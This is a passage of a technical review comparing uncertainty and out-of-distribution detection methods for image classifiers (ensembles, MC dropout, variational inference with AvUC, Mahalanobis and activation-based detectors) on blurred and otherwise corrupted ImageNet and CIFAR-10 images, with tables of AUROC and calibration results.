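| Spatter | 84.23 | **88.01** | 84.87 | 86.01 | 87.00 | 86.34 |
| Average | 88.12 | 91.43 | 89.58 | 90.61 | 91.46 | **92.08** |

The ensemble was worse than both dropout and plain SVI on Gaussian blur but better than both on average, and it beat each of them on ten of the 16 corruptions. SVI with AvUC still had the highest average, but its lead over the ensemble shrank from 2.1 points on Gaussian blur to 0.7 points overall.

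Krishnan and Tickoo describe SVI with AvUC as the best method for most corruptions. By AUROC, it leads on eight, the ensemble on six and SVI with AvUTS on two. By AUPR-out, SVI with AvUC leads on 12, because it narrowly beats the ensemble on elastic stretching and three kinds of noise.

The ensemble's advantage over the single network is largest on noise. With Gaussian noise, the ensemble makes 71 errors per thousand, compared with 148 for the single network, 142 for dropout and 83 for SVI with AvUC.

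Dropout has a lower AUROC than the single network on elastic stretching and on Gaussian, shot and impulse noise. On Gaussian noise, its detection accuracy is slightly higher than the single network's, but its AUPR-out is much lower, at 86.10 compared with 91.20. Clean images probably had many of the highest entropies under dropout, so a developer who flagged only the most uncertain images would catch fewer noisy ones than expected from the detection accuracy.

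Dropout's results for speckle noise are identical to last-layer dropout's on all four metrics, probably because of a copying error. Correcting it could change dropout's average slightly, but the correct value would have to be about 30 points higher to raise that average to the ensemble's.

No method detected brightness changes well (AUROC was between about 69 and 75), probably because brightened pictures keep most of the detail needed to classify them. *Expecting The Unexpected* (2023), a test of detectors on many kinds of shift, reports that a ResNet-50 classified 55.6 percent of brightened pictures correctly, compared with 15.0 percent under defocus blur and 5.7 percent under Gaussian noise. However, accuracy does not fully determine AUROC. The single network in Krishnan and Tickoo's test detected defocus blur better than Gaussian noise, although noise seems to reduce accuracy more.

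The appendix also covers the two last-layer methods. Last-layer dropout reached an AUROC of 96.04 on Gaussian blur, above the ensemble, and averaged 89.5 over the 16 corruptions, almost the same as full dropout. It takes little more compute than a single pass, so running full dropout with 128 passes doesn't seem worthwhile for this purpose. Last-layer SVI was worse than the single network on 14 of the 16 corruptions.

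### The benchmark behind the baselines

Krishnan and Tickoo reused predictions from the 2019 benchmark by Ovadia and colleagues for the single network, the ensemble and both forms of dropout. The benchmark tests how reliable uncertainty estimates remain when test data drift away from the training data. Ovadia and colleagues mention camera lenses becoming blurry as an everyday cause of such drift.

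The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images were corrupted in 16 ways at five severities, giving 80 corrupted versions of each test set. For ImageNet, each ResNet-50 was trained for 90 epochs. The ensemble had ten members, and the dropout methods used 128 forward passes per image. Each method's settings were tuned with an automated search on the other datasets, but not on ImageNet.

"Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?" (Ovadia et al., 2019) reports no ImageNet results for full stochastic variational inference (SVI) because the method proved difficult to get working at that size. Even on CIFAR-10, it had to be simplified by giving only one layer in each residual branch a distribution over its weights, removing batch normalisation and carefully tuning the starting values.

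The image tests mainly measured accuracy and the quality of the predicted probabilities. The table gives quartiles of calibration error over the 80 corrupted versions of ImageNet, and the median Brier score. The Brier score is the sum over all classes of the squared difference between the predicted probability and the true value (1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest), so lower is better.

| Method | ECE, lower quartile | ECE, median | ECE, upper quartile | Brier score, median |
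|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 5.7% | 10.2% | 16.4% | 0.733 |
| Temperature scaling | 3.1% | 7.2% | 12.9% | 0.726 |
| Deep ensemble | 2.2% | 3.2% | 5.3% | 0.667 |
| MC dropout | 1.7% | 4.3% | 10.9% | 0.754 |
| Last-layer dropout | 3.4% | 7.1% | 12.3% | 0.723 |
| Last-layer SVI | 6.5% | 10.6% | 14.8% | 0.766 |

Accuracy and calibration got worse for every method as the corruption grew stronger, but the ensemble degraded the least. Dropout was slightly better calibrated than the ensemble at the lower quartile, but its calibration error at the upper quartile was twice the ensemble's.

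Ovadia and colleagues conclude that dropout consistently outperformed temperature scaling and the last-layer methods. On ImageNet, this is true of calibration error but not of the Brier score, on which dropout did worse than even the single network. Dropout's confidence matched its accuracy fairly well, but its predictions were less informative.

To test whether ensembles do well simply because they contain more weights, Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in the single network and the dropout network on CIFAR-10. The wider networks were no more accurate or better calibrated under medium to strong corruption.

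The ensemble also did best on newsgroup posts and bacterial DNA. On advertising data, it was ahead at most levels of shift, but dropout had a better Brier score once more than 60 percent of the categorical values were randomized.

### Calibration and detection on ImageNet

These findings seem to conflict with the main blur test. Under strong corruption on ImageNet, the ensemble was better calibrated than both plain SVI and dropout, but it was the worst of the three at detecting Gaussian blur.

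Much of the conflict comes from comparing results on different sets of images. Krishnan and Tickoo's calibration errors are averages over 16 corruptions at severity 5, whereas the main detection test uses only one. When AUROC is averaged over the same 16 corruptions, SVI with AvUC does best, followed by SVI with AvUTS, the ensemble, plain SVI and dropout. The order is the same for average calibration error. The single network, its temperature-scaled version and the two last-layer methods rank below these five on both measures, but their order differs slightly between the two.

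On ImageNet as a whole, the better calibrated methods were usually the better detectors, but Gaussian blur was an exception. Krishnan and Tickoo do not list calibration errors for Gaussian blur alone, so the ensemble may also have been the worst calibrated of the three on those images. Nine methods are too few to show that better calibration causes better detection, especially since several share the same trained networks.

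### The reverse order on CIFAR-10

Of the four standard methods, plain SVI and dropout came first on ImageNet, followed by the ensemble and then the single network. This order was reversed in the same blur test on CIFAR-10 with 20-layer residual networks, where the single network came first, followed by the ensemble, dropout and SVI.

The table also gives results with photographs of house numbers as outliers and the average calibration error over 16 corruptions at severity 5. All values are percentages.

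| Method | Blur, AUROC | Blur, detection accuracy | House numbers, AUROC | House numbers, detection accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 92.36 | 85.78 | 96.53 | 91.60 | 31.5 |
| Single network, temperature scaling | 92.71 | 86.72 | 96.65 | 92.14 | 19.9 |
| Deep ensemble | 90.71 | 83.94 | 95.78 | 91.47 | 16.1 |
| MC dropout | 87.64 | 81.20 | 91.48 | 86.84 | 24.1 |
| SVI | 85.89 | 79.31 | 93.94 | 87.87 | 23.9 |
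| SVI, temperature scaling | 81.08 | 75.43 | 90.81 | 87.59 | – |
| SVI with AvUTS | 81.19 | 75.82 | 93.79 | 89.39 | 15.9 |
| SVI with AvUC | 95.54 | 88.43 | 99.35 | 97.16 | 13.7 |

The single network was by far the worst calibrated method in the table, but only SVI with AvUC and the temperature-scaled single network detected blur better. Plain SVI made 207 errors per thousand on blurred pictures, compared with 142 for the single network. A developer who chose SVI for a small-image classifier because of the ImageNet result would have got a worse detector than the single network.

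AvUTS shows even more clearly that calibration can improve while detection gets worse, because it changes only the temperature. It cut SVI's average calibration error from 23.9 to 15.9 percent but lowered its AUROC on blur from 85.89 to 81.19. Ordinary temperature scaling lowered SVI's AUROC by about as much. On ImageNet, both adjustments had raised it slightly.

SVI with AvUC was the best method on blurred CIFAR-10 and had the largest lead on house numbers, where it made 28 errors per thousand and the single network made 84. It beat plain SVI by 9.7 points on blurred CIFAR-10 but by only 1.2 on blurred ImageNet.

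More recent work has also found that the best calibrated method is not always the best detector. *VOLTA* (2026) reports that MC dropout reached an AUROC of 0.842 when CIFAR-10 networks were tested with CIFAR-100 images as outliers, compared with 0.802 for the paper's own method, although dropout was considerably worse calibrated.

### Whether the CIFAR-10 baselines are typical

The single network's lead over the ensemble on house numbers is unusual. *Confidence-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) tested a wider, 28-layer network on the same two datasets and found an AUROC of 0.960 for an ensemble and 0.939 for a single network. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) collects earlier results, including two more comparisons on these datasets in which the ensemble scored higher, 93.3 to 90.6 and 97.7 to 93.0. Zamyatin and colleagues' ensemble also scored higher than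 their single network on house numbers.

The other comparisons score the single network by its top probability instead of its entropy, which might account for part of the difference. The choice of network probably matters more. In *AdaFocal* (2022), a paper on a training loss for better calibration, an ordinary 110-layer residual network had an AUROC of 61.7 on house numbers, while a wider 26-layer network trained with the same loss reached 96.8. This 35-point gap is far larger than any difference between methods in Krishnan and Tickoo's table.

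Their single network, at 96.53, is therefore at the high end of a very wide range. This doesn't make the result wrong, but it does make it a poor basis for concluding that single networks generally beat ensembles on CIFAR-10. It is less clear whether the same caution applies to blur, because the two AdaFocal networks were much closer together on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, at 77.5 and 81.1.

### How fair the comparison was

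The biggest problem with the ImageNet test is that the baselines and the variational networks came from different training runs. Krishnan and Tickoo started their variational networks from a pretrained ResNet-50 in the software package torchvision, not one from Ovadia and colleagues.

Plain SVI beat the single network by 3.0 points on Gaussian blur. Some of that lead could come from the starting weights or the extra training instead of the distribution over weights. Krishnan and Tickoo used the torchvision network to test how well AvUTS improves calibration, but they do not report its detection scores. It would be easy to measure that network's AUROC on the blurred images before and after 50 more epochs of ordinary training. If the AUROC after training were close to 96, little of the lead would be due to SVI.

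Comparisons are more reliable between networks that share starting weights or a training recipe. SVI with AvUC used the same starting weights and training settings as plain SVI, so the AvUC loss is the most likely reason for its 1.2-point gain on ImageNet. The ensemble and the single network share a training recipe, so the ensemble's 2.1-point gain is also fairly reliable. The near tie between dropout and SVI is harder to interpret because the two methods started from different networks.

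The detection tables also give one value per method and no spread over random seeds. The sampling error of 0.06 points covers only the choice of test photographs. Training the same network again could change its AUROC by more than that, and differences of a few tenths of a point, such as the gain from temperature scaling, may not appear in a second run. Repeating a published result can produce much larger differences. *AdaFocal* could not reproduce an earlier paper's AUROC of 96.7 on house numbers and obtained 90.3 instead.

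Krishnan and Tickoo were also testing their own method, so they had more reason to refine it than to refine the baselines. Another appendix shows how the weight β on the AvUC loss affects calibration on CIFAR-10 test images with Gaussian blur at severity 3. Calibration error falls as β increases to 3, the value they used throughout, and rises after that. They do not say that they chose β this way. If they did, they tuned it on the same corruption as in the main detection test, though at a lower severity and for calibration instead of detection. Accuracy barely changed with β, so it would have given little guidance in choosing the value.

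None of this would easily explain why SVI with AvUC leads by so much on CIFAR-10 and house numbers. But its lead over the ensemble on ImageNet is small enough that it could plausibly disappear in an independent repeat with matched starting weights.

### Later tests of blur and of the AvUC loss

No one seems to have published a repeat of the full ImageNet test. The closest later experiment is in *On Stein Variational Neural Network Ensembles* (2021), which studies ensembles whose members are pushed apart during training. It blurs FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 with Gaussian kernels whose σ ranges from 0.1 to 3 pixels. The kernels are only 7 pixels wide, so the strongest setting blurs about as much as a full kernel with a σ of 1.8, which is still stronger than severity 5 on CIFAR-10.

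On blurred FashionMNIST, an ordinary deep ensemble had the highest AUROC of the methods in its group, but its accuracy also fell fastest. Some of the new ensembles kept more of their accuracy but had a lower AUROC. The paper interprets the ordinary ensemble's high AUROC as a tendency to treat corrupted images as outliers, and possibly as a sign of overfitting. Because a classifier can have a high AUROC on blurred images while losing the most accuracy, it makes sense to report accuracy on those images alongside AUROC.

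*Expert load matters* (2023) tested a softened version of the AvUC loss without variational inference. It trained networks on CIFAR-100 and used noisy CIFAR-100 pictures and house numbers as outliers. With the top probability as the score, ordinary training plus the softened AvUC loss gave an AUROC of 73.6 on the noisy pictures and 78.0 on the house numbers. The paper's own loss, designed to reach high accuracy while sending few cases to a human expert, always gave the highest AUROC, which is another case of researchers finding that their own method works best. Still, the results suggest that the large gains from AvUC on CIFAR-10 may not carry over to other datasets or to networks without a distribution over their weights.

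New uncertainty methods are still commonly tested on corrupted images, though not always against the same alternatives. *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* (2026) averages AUPR over 19 corruptions of CIFAR-10 and compares seven methods, none of them an ensemble, dropout or SVI. An ordinary network scored 56.4 at severity 1 and 75.0 at severity 5, while the best scores were 59.0 and 79.7. Even at severity 5, the corruptions were on average much harder to detect than Gaussian blur was for Krishnan and Tickoo's single network, whose AUPR on blurred CIFAR-10 was 93.8 for clean images and 89.9 for blurred ones.

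## What other corruption benchmarks found

The networks in the comparison where SVI with AvUC took the lead under heavy Gaussian blur came from different training runs. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) avoided this problem by starting every method from the same pretrained ResNet-50 and training it for 50 more epochs on ImageNet. Each method was tuned on validation data, and its best settings were then run with five random seeds. The paper compares 18 methods, including a deep ensemble of five networks, MC dropout and SWAG. The plain network classified 78.5 percent of clean images correctly.

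The detection test mixes equal numbers of clean ImageNet pictures and ImageNet-C pictures at severity 2, with all the corruption types pooled. These corruptions are much milder than blur at severity 5, but they still cut accuracy by 27 percent. For methods that give several predictions per picture, Mucsányi and colleagues tried up to fourteen formulas for the outlier score, including predictive entropy, average entropy and mutual information, and reported the best one for each method. This keeps a poorly chosen score from making a method look bad, but it favors methods with many formulas to try over those with only one.

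### Ensembles under mild and strong corruption

At severity 2, the best method was the Mahalanobis detector, which measures how far a picture's internal features lie from those of the training classes. It was the only method trained on a mix of clean pictures and severity 2 corruptions, the same kind of tuning on test corruptions that OD-test is designed to prevent. At severity 3, a shallow ensemble and the deep ensemble overtook it and remained the two best methods through severity 5. At severities 4 and 5, the Mahalanobis detector did worse than the plain network.

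A shallow ensemble is one network with several output layers, trained together on their averaged prediction. At severity 2, it was the best of the methods that produce several predictions, ahead of the deep ensemble, MC dropout, SWAG and a last-layer Laplace approximation (a Gaussian over the last layer's weights, with its width set by the curvature of the loss). It was also fast, taking 0.065 seconds per batch on ImageNet, compared with 0.061 for the plain network and 2.1 for MC dropout.

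This result is somewhat surprising, because the many small classifiers that Gillis, Spadon and colleagues trained on fixed features did not reliably improve detection. The difference may arise because a shallow ensemble trains its shared network along with its output layers. Disagreement between the output layers does not seem to explain the shallow ensemble's success, since its performance dropped to about that of the plain network when Mucsányi and colleagues scored it by mutual information.

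Mutual information did poorly for other methods too, and average entropy almost always detected corrupted images better. With MC dropout, measures of disagreement did about as well as the other scores under mild corruption but fell behind as the corruption grew stronger, much as Schweighofer and colleagues found on CIFAR-10. Average entropy and mutual information, the two parts of the entropy, also ranked images similarly, with a rank correlation of at least 0.78 for all twelve methods that have both.

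The benchmark results favor deep ensembles over MC dropout when many corruptions are mixed together, as does the average over 16 corruptions in Krishnan and Tickoo's test. The deep ensemble may even have been at a disadvantage, because its five members apparently all started from the same pretrained weights and so probably disagreed less than networks with separate random starts would. But the pooled test can't show whether dropout still beats an ensemble on Gaussian blur alone.

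It also can't confirm SVI's lead, because none of the 18 methods was a mean-field variational network or used the AvUC loss.

Results on small images are again a poor guide to results on ImageNet. Mucsányi and colleagues repeated the detection test on CIFAR-10 with a wide residual network and ranked every combination of method and score on both datasets. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.37.

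### Detectors that need one network

The Mahalanobis detector comes from the paper by Lee and colleagues that also defined the three detection metrics. Let h(x) be the features in one layer of the network, μ_c the average features of training pictures from class c, and Σ the covariance matrix of the features around their class averages. The outlier score is the squared distance to the nearest class:

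$$d(x) = \min_c \; (h(x) - \mu_c)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} (h(x) - \mu_c)$$

The inverse covariance matrix makes a deviation count for more in directions where training pictures vary little. If two uncorrelated features have variances of 4 and 0.25, and a picture lies 2 away from the nearest class average on each, the first adds 2²/4 = 1 to the score and the second adds 2²/0.25 = 16.

The full version computes this distance in several layers, after slightly changing the picture to bring it closer to the nearest class. A logistic regression then learns how much weight to give each layer, which requires example outliers. Mucsányi and colleagues explain the detector's decline by noting that the weights that work best for mild corruption may not suit strong corruption.

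A related method, Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU), came last at severity 2, with an AUROC of 0.675. DDU uses only the features just before the last layer and gives each class its own covariance matrix. It may have done poorly because it had too little data to estimate each matrix. ResNet-50 has 2,048 of these features, but ImageNet has only about 1,300 training images per class, so each class's covariance matrix has no inverse without some correction. The Mahalanobis detector uses all 1.3 million images to estimate a single shared matrix.

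Nearest-neighbour detectors do not require each class to have a particular shape. They store the features of each training picture, usually scaled to length one, and score a new picture by the distance from its features to the k-th closest stored set. Storing 2,048 numbers for each of ImageNet's training pictures takes about 10 gigabytes at four bytes per number.

Activation-based detectors change the features before computing an ordinary score. ReAct limits every feature to a maximum c, so with c = 2 the features 0.5, 1 and 6 become 0.5, 1 and 2. It then computes the logits and their energy score from the limited features. The idea is that some outliers produce a few extremely large features, which inflate the logits and make the network look confident. ASH sets most of a picture's smaller features to zero and adjusts the rest.

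GradNorm uses both the features and the prediction. It measures how strongly the last layer's weights would change if one trained the network to give the picture equal probability for every class. With K classes, this works out as

$$G(x) = \sum_j |h_j| \; \sum_k \left| p_k - \tfrac{1}{K} \right|$$

and a low value marks an outlier. If blur both shrinks the features and flattens the prediction, both factors fall.

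### BROAD

*Expecting The Unexpected*, presented at NeurIPS 2024, compares 17 out-of-distribution detectors on a benchmark called BROAD, which has five kinds of outlier: corrupted pictures, pictures of new classes, adversarial attacks, computer-generated images, and photographs that show two or more ImageNet classes. The corruptions are defocus blur, Gaussian noise, snow and brightness, all at severity 5. None of the detectors trained on outliers, so the Mahalanobis detector either used one layer or averaged the layers with equal weights.

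The table shows AUROC (%) for a ResNet-50 on corrupted images. ViM combines the logits with the part of the features outside the main directions of the training data. DICE ignores last-layer weights that usually contribute little.

| Detector | Defocus blur | Gaussian noise | Snow | Brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 94.1 | 94.9 | 87.6 | 70.3 |
| Energy | 96.6 | 97.9 | 94.3 | 75.8 |
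| ReAct | 94.9 | 97.0 | 94.1 | 73.3 |
| ASH | 96.6 | 97.8 | 94.2 | 75.9 |
| DICE | 97.8 | 98.1 | 93.5 | 76.2 |
| GradNorm | 98.0 | 97.0 | 90.1 | 72.5 |
| ViM | 83.9 | 97.1 | 94.2 | 72.8 |
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 68.9 | 96.4 | 78.7 | 57.0 |
| Mahalanobis, all layers | 92.9 | 99.5 | 91.3 | 74.0 |

Energy, which takes almost no extra computation, beat the top probability on all four corruptions, by about as much as an ensemble gains. Krishnan and Tickoo's single network scored almost the same on defocus blur and brightness as the top probability did in this test, so a rough comparison between the two tests seems reasonable. On defocus blur, GradNorm reached 98.0 with one network, slightly above the 97.2 of SVI with AvUC, Krishnan and Tickoo's best method. This suggests that a developer should try a different score before training more networks, though it doesn't prove that GradNorm is better,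 because the networks and image files differ.

Distance-based detectors had particular trouble with blur. A version of the Mahalanobis detector that uses only the first block of layers scored 98.3 on noise but 46.4 on defocus blur, slightly worse than guessing. Early layers mostly respond to edges and fine texture, which noise greatly increases and blur removes. An image with little texture may well lie closer to the average features than a sharp one does.

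The methods ranked differently on images of new classes. Across three datasets of these images, ViM had the highest average AUROC, at 81.6, compared with 73.8 for energy and 67.3 for the top probability. Limiting extremely large features with ReAct raised the energy score's average to 79.7 but lowered its AUROC on defocus blur from 96.6 to 94.9.

*Expecting The Unexpected* concludes that detectors are reliable only on the kinds of outlier their designers had in mind. ViM's drop in score on blurred pictures supports this, as does the Mahalanobis detector's performance on photographs with several classes, where the all-layer version scored 30.0. But the conclusion is too strong for heavy corruption, since most of these detectors were developed to detect new classes and most still scored above 90 on blur, noise and snow.

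A combination of detectors was more consistent. It gives each picture several scores and flags the picture if that set of scores has a low density under a mixture of ten Gaussians, fitted to the scores of correctly classified clean pictures. This can flag an unusual combination even when each score is ordinary. A fast version with five scores added 19 percent to the ResNet-50's running time and reached 98.1 on defocus blur, 99.4 on noise, 95.0 on snow and 73.8 on brightness.

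The best combination averaged 73.9 over all five kinds of outlier with the ResNet-50, about 1.9 points above the best single detector, SHE, which averaged 71.9. The paper reports an improvement of 4.0 points over the best single detector, but this is the gap to ReAct.

### A vision transformer on the same corruptions

*Expecting The Unexpected* also tests a vision transformer, which splits a picture into patches and lets every patch influence the others. It classified 42 percent of the pictures with defocus blur correctly, compared with 15 percent for the ResNet-50, and 76 percent of the brightened ones, compared with 56 percent. Its AUROC results on corrupted pictures were:

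| Detector | Defocus blur | Gaussian noise | Snow | Brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 88.8 | 85.7 | 77.1 | 62.8 |
| Energy | 94.5 | 91.2 | 83.5 | 66.1 |
| GradNorm | 99.0 | 88.3 | 83.2 | 69.5 |
| DICE | 96.6 | 80.9 | 87.1 | 82.1 |
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 82.3 | 97.2 | 85.1 | 68.6 |
| Mahalanobis, all layers | 99.7 | 100.0 | 96.1 | 86.3 |

The top probability detected every corruption less well than it did with the ResNet-50. One would expect this if a classifier's confidence drops less when its accuracy drops less. A better classifier can therefore seem less able to detect corruption on this kind of test.

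The all-layer Mahalanobis distance, by contrast, detected nearly every blurred or noisy picture. It scored 86.3 on brightness, far above any ResNet-50 result here or in Krishnan and Tickoo's comparison. But the transformer labels three quarters of the brightened pictures correctly, so rejecting the flagged pictures would discard many that it can classify.

The choice of layer matters even more for the transformer. With only the first block, the Mahalanobis detector scored 7.0 on snow. It separated clean pictures from snowy ones well, but it rated the clean ones as more anomalous. A developer without snowy pictures would have no way of knowing this.

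For the transformer, the last-layer version was the best detector of new classes, with an average AUROC of 97.4, compared with 89.2 for the all-layer version. The best choice of layers therefore also depends on the kind of outlier. These results come from one trained network of each type, so the detectors might rank differently on another transformer.

### Whether detectors respond more to corruption than to new objects

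A sharp photograph of an unknown object usually differs from ImageNet in other ways too, such as source or style, and a detector may respond to those differences. To separate the two effects, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, built a set of 31,807 images in 637 new classes from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that contains the usual 1,000 classes. They removed classes above or below a known class in the collection's hierarchy, such as "frozen dessert", which includes the known class "ice cream". They also removed all organisms, whose categories overlap inconsistently, and spent 20 hours going through the remaining classes to select those that people can tell apart from known ones.

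They then tested nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks. In the table, images from new classes are always the outliers. In the second column of numbers, corrupted ImageNet-C images count as in-distribution, as in full-spectrum detection.

| Detector | AUROC against clean pictures | AUROC against corrupted pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 79.8 | 55.5 |
| Energy | 79.9 | 51.5 |
| ASH | 79.5 | 51.5 |
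| ViM | 79.8 | 46.4 |
| Mahalanobis | 64.8 | 43.6 |
| ReAct | 63.4 | 41.4 |
| Nearest neighbours | 59.3 | 39.7 |

A value below 50 means that, more often than not, the detector rates a corrupted picture of a known object as more of an outlier than a clean picture of an unknown one. Yang and colleagues conclude that newer detectors are more sensitive to covariate shift than the top probability is. ViM gives the clearest evidence because it matches the top probability when the pictures of known objects are clean but scores nine points lower when they are corrupted. The nearest-neighbour result is harder to interpret because that detector was already poor at finding new classes among clean pictures, which would lower both of its values.

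Zooming in on a picture can be enough to make detectors rate it as less familiar. A ResNet-50 correctly labelled a picture of an ostrich with almost complete confidence, and its confidence was still 98 percent after the researchers zoomed in. Before the zoom, energy, ViM and ReAct each rated the picture as more familiar than 99 percent of the new-class pictures. Afterwards, the figure was 84 percent for energy and about 61 percent for ViM and ReAct.

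Yang and colleagues also ran seven detectors on five ResNet-50 networks with random, untrained weights. As expected, the detectors did no better than guessing on pictures of new classes. On ImageNet-C at severity 5, however, they flagged blurred pictures more often than clean ones and noisy pictures less often. Some of the ability to detect blur must therefore come from simple image properties that affect the size of a network's features, whatever the network has learned.

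This sensitivity is a fault when the goal is to find new objects, but it may be useful for catching a blurred lens, provided that it works in the right direction for that kind of blur. The untrained networks would have failed on heavy noise, and ViM did worse than the top probability on defocus blur in BROAD, although it was more sensitive to corruption on average.

The newer detectors also helped little with new classes when the pictures came from a similar source. ASH beat the top probability by 5.5 points on OpenImage-O, a popular set of new-class pictures from another collection, but no detector beat the top probability by even one point on the cleaner set.

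### A single network with a possibilistic output

By 2026, researchers were also changing what a single network predicts. *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning*, accepted at the ICML conference that year, trains a network to give each class k an amount of evidence α_k instead of only a probability. The evidence is a smooth function of the logit and is always greater than 1. With K classes and a total α₀, the prediction and the outlier score are

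$$p_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{\alpha_0}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{\alpha_0}, \qquad \alpha_0 = \sum_k \alpha_k$$

Suppose one picture gets evidence of 12, 12 and 6 for three classes, and another gets 2.4, 2.4 and 1.2. Both have probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and therefore the same entropy, but their outlier scores are 0.1 and 0.5.

The method uses possibility theory, in which every prediction has a plausibility between 0 and 1 and the most plausible one always has 1. Complete ignorance means a plausibility of 1 for every prediction, which is impossible with ordinary probabilities because they have to sum to 1. A set of network weights is plausible if it fits the training data well, and a prediction is as plausible as the best-fitting weights that produce it.

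Finding those weights for every prediction would take far too long, so the paper assumes that a large network can change its prediction for one training picture without fitting the others any worse. Training then reduces to a short formula that lowers the plausibility of predictions the label does not support, plus a penalty on evidence for wrong classes. The derivation covers only labelled training pictures, so whether the evidence will be low for a blurred photograph has to be tested.

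The direct comparison with ordinary ten-network ensembles uses new kinds of images rather than corrupted ones. The table gives AUPR-in for ResNet-50 networks trained to recognise bird species or dog breeds. The last column is for an ensemble of possibilistic networks.

| Training set | Outliers | One possibilistic network | Ordinary ensemble | Possibilistic ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | Scenes | 59.4 | 47.2 | 69.3 |
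| Birds | Textures | 67.8 | 71.3 | 72.2 |
| Birds | ImageNet-O | 89.5 | 89.0 | 91.0 |
| Dogs | Scenes | 78.8 | 75.9 | 85.7 |
| Dogs | Textures | 82.4 | 85.8 | 86.4 |
| Dogs | ImageNet-O | 95.5 | 96.8 | 97.0 |

A single possibilistic network clearly beat the ensemble on scenes but did worse on textures. Ensembling the possibilistic networks improved results in every row, by almost ten points for birds against scenes, so ensembles are still useful with the new output.

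The single network also classified birds more accurately than the ensemble (56 percent against 53 percent), which may explain part of its advantage. The paper's results on corrupted CIFAR-10 images don't include ensembles, so they can't show whether one possibilistic network would also match an ensemble on blur.

### Which method led where

No benchmark here compares all the main candidates. BROAD does not test deep ensembles, MC dropout, SVI or nearest-neighbour detectors, and the comparison by Mucsányi and colleagues does not test activation-based detectors. Each leading method in the table is therefore the best of a different group. The BROAD rows leave out combinations of detectors.

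| Kind of outlier | Test | Network | Leader | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption | ImageNet-C, severity 2 | ResNet-50 | Mahalanobis, trained on severity 2 | – |
| Corruption | ImageNet-C, severities 3 to 5 | ResNet-50 | Shallow and deep ensembles | – |
| Corruption | BROAD, defocus blur | ResNet-50 | GradNorm | 98.0 |
| Corruption | BROAD, Gaussian noise | ResNet-50 | Mahalanobis, all layers | 99.5 |
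| Corruption | BROAD, snow | ResNet-50 | Energy | 94.3 |
| Corruption | BROAD, brightness | ResNet-50 | DICE | 76.2 |
| Corruption | BROAD, all four corruptions | Vision transformer | Mahalanobis, all layers | 86.3 to 100.0 |
| New classes | BROAD, average of three sets | ResNet-50 | ViM | 81.6 |
| New classes | BROAD, average of three sets | Vision transformer | Mahalanobis, last layer | 97.4 |
| New classes | ImageNet-OOD pictures | 13 convolutional networks | Largest cosine similarity to a class | 80.7 |
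| New classes | Birds against scenes | ResNet-50 | Possibilistic ensemble | 69.3 (AUPR-in) |

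## Whether a higher detection score means better uncertainty

A method can achieve a higher AUROC for detecting blurred images by getting worse at recognising them. A classifier that still recognises a blurred terrier should stay confident, but its outlier score is then low and the benchmark counts the image as a missed outlier. A less robust classifier may become uncertain because it no longer recognises the terrier, which the benchmark counts as a successful detection.

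Because AUROC is an average over outliers, it splits exactly into two parts:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = a\,A_{\text{right}} + (1-a)\,A_{\text{wrong}}$$

A classifier's AUROC on blurred pictures is a × A_right + (1 − a) × A_wrong, where a is its accuracy on those pictures, A_right is the AUROC with only the correctly labelled ones as outliers, and A_wrong is the same for the mislabelled ones. Suppose two classifiers both have an A_right of 0.80 and an A_wrong of 0.98, but one labels 40 percent of the blurred pictures correctly and the other only 15 percent. Their AUROCs are 0.908 and 0.953. The less accurate classifier scores 4.5 points higher, although its uncertainty is no better on either kind of picture. A more accurate classifier may also be more confident about the pictures it labels correctly, which would lower its A_right and widen the gap.

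### Stein ensembles under blur

*On Stein Variational Neural Network Ensembles* provides an example. The study trains n networks together and updates the weights w_i of each one in the direction

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \Big[ k(w_j, w_i)\, \nabla_{w_j} \log p(w_j \mid D) + \nabla_{w_j} k(w_j, w_i) \Big]$$

where k measures how similar two networks are. The first term improves the fit to the training data D, and the second pushes similar networks apart. If k is zero for every pair of different networks, the push disappears and the result is an ordinary deep ensemble. Some versions apply the push to the networks' predictions instead of their weights.

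The deep ensemble with the highest AUROC on blurred FashionMNIST pictures also lost accuracy fastest. On clean pictures its accuracy was similar to that of the other methods, at 88.9 percent in a group of seven that ranged from 87.8 to 89.1 percent. When the outliers were handwritten digits, its AUROC was 0.938, the second lowest of the seven, and the best was 0.974. A digit has no correct label among classes of clothing, so recognising one cannot help or hurt any network. The deep ensemble had the highest AUROC only when the outliers still had correct labels that it could get wrong.

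A similar contrast appeared among the methods that add random noise to the updates. The method without repulsion between networks behaved much like the deep ensemble under blur, but had the lowest AUROC on digits, at 0.902. The size of the effect is hard to judge because the networks are small and the study shows the blur results only as curves.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) give more direct evidence that training for uncertainty can make a classifier less robust. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, they trained two 18-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10, and also trained one of them to give every class equal probability on a separate set of outlier images. This improved detection for most of the new-class outliers they tried, but reduced accuracy on shifted images of the known classes by more than 10 percent.

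### What fragility can explain in the main tests

Failure on corrupted images does not seem to explain why SVI with AvUC scored highest for detection in Krishnan and Tickoo's ImageNet test. They report that its accuracy was comparable to the ensemble's. Its negative log-likelihood, averaged over 16 corruptions at severity 5, was also close to the ensemble's and better than the single network's. Both results should have been worse if failure explained its lead. These are averages, though, so they don't show how accurate it was on Gaussian blur alone.

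The case for MC dropout is weaker because its negative log-likelihood was worse than the single network's, even though its AUROC on blur was three points higher. Some of that lead could come from lost accuracy, but checking this would require its accuracy on the blurred images.

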